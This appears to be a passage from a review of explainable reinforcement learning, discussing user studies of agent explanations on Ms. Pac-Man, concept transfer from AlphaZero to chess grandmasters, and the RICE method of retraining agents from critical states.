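On a similar rhyming task, Gemma-2-2B showed no planning by this test and seemed to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. When writing code, it planned some words and improvised others, even within the same task. A model can therefore produce a sensible sequence without planning it, and evidence that one model plans doesn't show that another model solves the same task the same way.

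*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves on a board. The researchers made 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, then copied the model's activations on one board into its run on the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when nothing was copied and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying activations at three earlier layers had no effect. The results locate where the model turns information about the board into a move, but don't show whether it considered what would happen afterwards.

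## Do the explanations help people predict, learn from or repair an agent?

A person can read an accurate explanation of an agent and still not know what the agent will do next. To find out whether explanations help, researchers show them to people and then give those people a task. Such studies are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a study with users.

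### Tasks with and without a right answer

The usual tasks would look like this in the key-and-door game:

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Predict the next move | Will the agent take the key or the coin? |
| Name the goal | Is it after the treasure, or does it collect keys? |
| Choose the better agent | Which of these two agents earns more? |
| Find a fault | In which position does it need more training? |
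| Rate the explanation | Was this clear and helpful? |

Most earlier studies used the first task. Someone could pass it by noticing that the agent always goes for keys, without knowing there is a door. Choosing the better agent has a similar weakness, because one agent may look more skilful in the clips.

People can name an agent's goal only if they have some idea of what its moves are for. The researcher marks their answers against the reward used in training, which is convenient but imperfect. An agent rewarded for opening doors may have learned only to go for anything shaped like a key, and a person who noticed this would be marked wrong.

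Finding a fault is closest to what a developer needs. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) mentions one study in which summaries of an agent's play helped people identify situations where it needed more training.

Satisfaction ratings show whether people liked an explanation or felt that they understood it, and there is no right answer to check them against. They are weak evidence that anyone has understood the agent, because a simple, false explanation can also make people feel that they understand. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether an explanation is confusing or too long.

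### Important moments or saliency maps?

Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One played for the ordinary points, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The researchers then made a short video of each agent showing five moments of its play, each with the ten states before and after it.

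They recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw moments picked at random from the agent's play. The other two saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that skips moments too similar to those already chosen. In each pair, one group also saw a saliency map drawn in green over the video.

The researchers had to change HIGHLIGHTS to measure importance by the gap in estimated value between the best and second-best actions, instead of between the best and worst. Two of their agents were biased against some of the nine joystick actions, so the value estimates for those actions could be arbitrarily low.

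In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. In the second, they chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a bonus payment for picking the one that scored more. The averages were:

| Video | Score for objects | Chose the better agent (%) | Satisfaction in first task (1–5) |
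|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54 | 3.17 |
| Random moments, with maps | 0.73 | 65 | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70 | 3.63 |
| Important moments, with maps | 2.55 | 71 | 3.52 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the second task. Choosing important moments significantly improved the object scores, with and without maps. It also helped people pick the better agent, but that difference was significant only between the groups without maps.

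Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task, and with random moments, the object score fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for a decline would have given about 0.035, but they hadn't planned one, so the result only hints at harm. Satisfaction, however, hardly differed between the two groups.

The maps may have helped in a way the object scores did not measure. Among people who saw important moments, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, scoring 2.13 against 1.50 ($p = 0.088$). They more often noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. But in the first task, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting, so some people probably ignored it.

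### Guessing what an agent wants

Towers and colleagues also used Ms. Pac-Man, but asked people to identify each agent's goal. They trained four agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The last goal tested whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. One kind of explanation was a video of what the agent did after a similar screen during training. Another used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The other two explained only the next move, one with a sentence describing it and the other with a SARFA saliency map.

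| Explanation | Correct (%) | Confident answers (%) | Confident answers that were correct (%) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0 | 68 | 57 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9 | 45 | 37 | 3.01 |
| Next move in words | 28.7 | 55 | 28 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5 | 47 | 24 | 3.23 |

"Confident" here includes "very confident". Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Only the video led to clearly better answers than guessing for every goal, and people who watched it were still wrong almost half the time. They were best at identifying the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts, which they got right 69.3 per cent of the time. They identified the dot-eating agent correctly only 40.5 per cent of the time, and often mistook it for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts.

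The expected rewards mainly helped people identify one goal. They recognised the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged about 30 per cent for the other three agents. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise that agent just by noticing the minus sign.

Describing the next move seemed to help people recognise the agent that tried to survive, which they did 46.5 per cent of the time. But participants chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. Some of this success may come from people tending to assume that an agent is trying to survive.

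With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. The map showed which parts of the screen affected the agent's next move, but people had to guess the move's purpose.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanation worked. They said they understood the sentence about the next move almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they answered correctly only about half as often. The expected rewards got the lowest average ratings for confidence, ease and understanding but led to the second-highest accuracy. When people were very confident after reading about the next move, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time.

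The study has some limits. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. The agents also sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals. Towers had worked on three of the four methods, all except SARFA, although two of the three did badly for most goals.

### Do people need to see the consequences?

The two explanations that showed the future did better than the two that showed only the next move. This fits the idea that people need to see consequences to understand a goal, but the best explanation was also the only video, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. People may work out an agent's goal just by watching it for a while, and no group in the study watched an ordinary clip of play for comparison.

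In the study by Huber and colleagues, all four groups saw what happened after each selected moment. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore came from showing better moments, not from adding consequences, so this study doesn't settle the question either.

Some evidence suggests that reward decomposition, which divides the expected return by type of reward, helps people understand an agent. Huber and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anderson and co-authors compared it with saliency maps and with a combination of the two, asking participants to describe how the agent made its decisions. Reward decomposition and the combination both led to significantly better descriptions, while saliency maps alone had only a marginal effect ($p = 0.086$).

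Later results were less encouraging. In 2023, Septon and co-authors combined reward decomposition with summaries of important moments and asked people which of two agents they preferred. In the user study of GANterfactual-RL, people had to identify the rewards that mattered most to an agent. Towers and colleagues report that users in both studies did poorly despite high confidence.

Two studies of what-if explanations also had mixed results. People predicted an agent's moves better with RACCER's reachable positions than with redrawn screens, but were no better at choosing an agent to suit a stated preference. Causal graphs did better than SHAP values in the small MicroRTS study, but its questions were about consequences, which the graphs included, so the test favoured them.

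None of these studies showed people the outcomes of two moves side by side. A future study could test this in the key-and-door game. One group would see a saliency map of the first screen, a second would see two short clips, one for the key and one for the coin, and a third would see only the clip of what the agent actually did. The researcher could then ask all three groups what the agent should do if the door were bricked up. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether seeing the alternative helped, or whether watching the agent's own play was enough.

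So far, explanations that show consequences have usually done better than explanations of a single move, especially on questions about goals and later events. It is still unclear how much of this advantage comes from the consequences themselves.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's games

Even the best human players may be able to learn from a strong agent. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players don't usually use, and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

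They represent a concept as a list of numbers $v$, which gives a weight to each activation in one layer of the network. To find it, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse line from the same search tree:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and worse lines, and $T$ is the line length. The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For a plan meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps most weights at zero. As written, the conditions allow every weight to be zero, so a useful search needs a further requirement, such as a minimum difference between the lines.

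To find the useful concepts among the many candidates, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that rarely agreed with the final network about the best move in positions related to the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could reconstruct them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

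In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the advanced pawn weakened Black's king. White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

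The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried about a dozen puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first or last stage at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
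|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, an increase from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

The improvement is encouraging, but no comparison group of grandmasters took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions, so practice alone may have helped. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. Each stage had only four puzzles per concept, so a few slightly easier ones could also change the result considerably.

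The student network learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which served as a control. A similar control for the grandmasters would have been to teach some of them with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. If those grandmasters had improved as much as the others on the final test, the particular concepts would not have mattered.

Counting only matching moves may also have missed some of what the players knew. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes cases where a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

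The grandmasters learned from positions and continuations, much as they would from a puzzle book, without seeing the lists of numbers or a name for any concept. Their scores are some evidence that AlphaZero's lines can teach people to find similar moves, but they can't show that AlphaZero chose those moves because of the concepts.

### Restarting from critical states

An explanation might also help repair an agent. In some methods, people watch an agent fail and point out what it should have done. RICE, by Cheng and colleagues, needs no human judgment. It continues training the agent from the state its mask marks as most critical in a recorded game.

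RICE starts only some games from these critical states and the rest from the normal beginning:

$$\mu(s) = \beta\, d(s) + (1-\beta)\,\rho(s)$$

where $\mu$ is the new distribution of starting states, $d$ is the distribution of critical states, $\rho$ is the normal one, and $\beta$ sets the mixture. Training also includes a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The best results came from starting a quarter or half of the games at critical states. Starting all of them there worked poorly, since the agent could overfit to those states.

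Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots and four applications. They compared it with ordinary further training, and with a version of RICE that starts from randomly chosen states instead of critical ones. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
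| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Evading malware detectors | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

RICE had the highest average in every task. For the four robots, however, random states alone produced between 86 and 94 per cent of RICE's improvement, so the explanation added little. The explanation mattered much more in the four applications, where random states produced at most 42 per cent of the improvement and made the network-defence agent worse. The malware result is less certain because its standard deviations were around 8 points and the researchers found flaws in the task's design.

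A higher return doesn't by itself show that the explanation was correct. When Cheng and colleagues used the same critical states in the repair method from the original StateMask paper, which starts every game from those states, the driving agent's score fell from 10.30 to 7.62. The same explanation therefore helped the agent under one repair method and harmed it under the other.

The comparison with random states is more informative because only the choice of states differs. It shows that the critical states were better places to practise in the four applications. But a good place to practise isn't necessarily where the result was decided. In the key-and-door game, a mistake does the most harm when the agent is at the door with the key, but an agent that already opens the door every time won't improve by practising there. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest leaving out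 critical states where the agent's policy has already settled.

The opposite can happen too. An agent that fetches the key but then walks round the door needs practice at the door. A random move there would raise its return, so with a small bonus for random moves, RICE's mask would treat the door as unimportant. It would mark the start as critical, where the agent's games already begin.

The fidelity test replaces the agent's moves in the chosen states with random ones, which checks more directly whether those states affected the result. Cheng and colleagues found that RICE's mask scored about as well as StateMask on this test.
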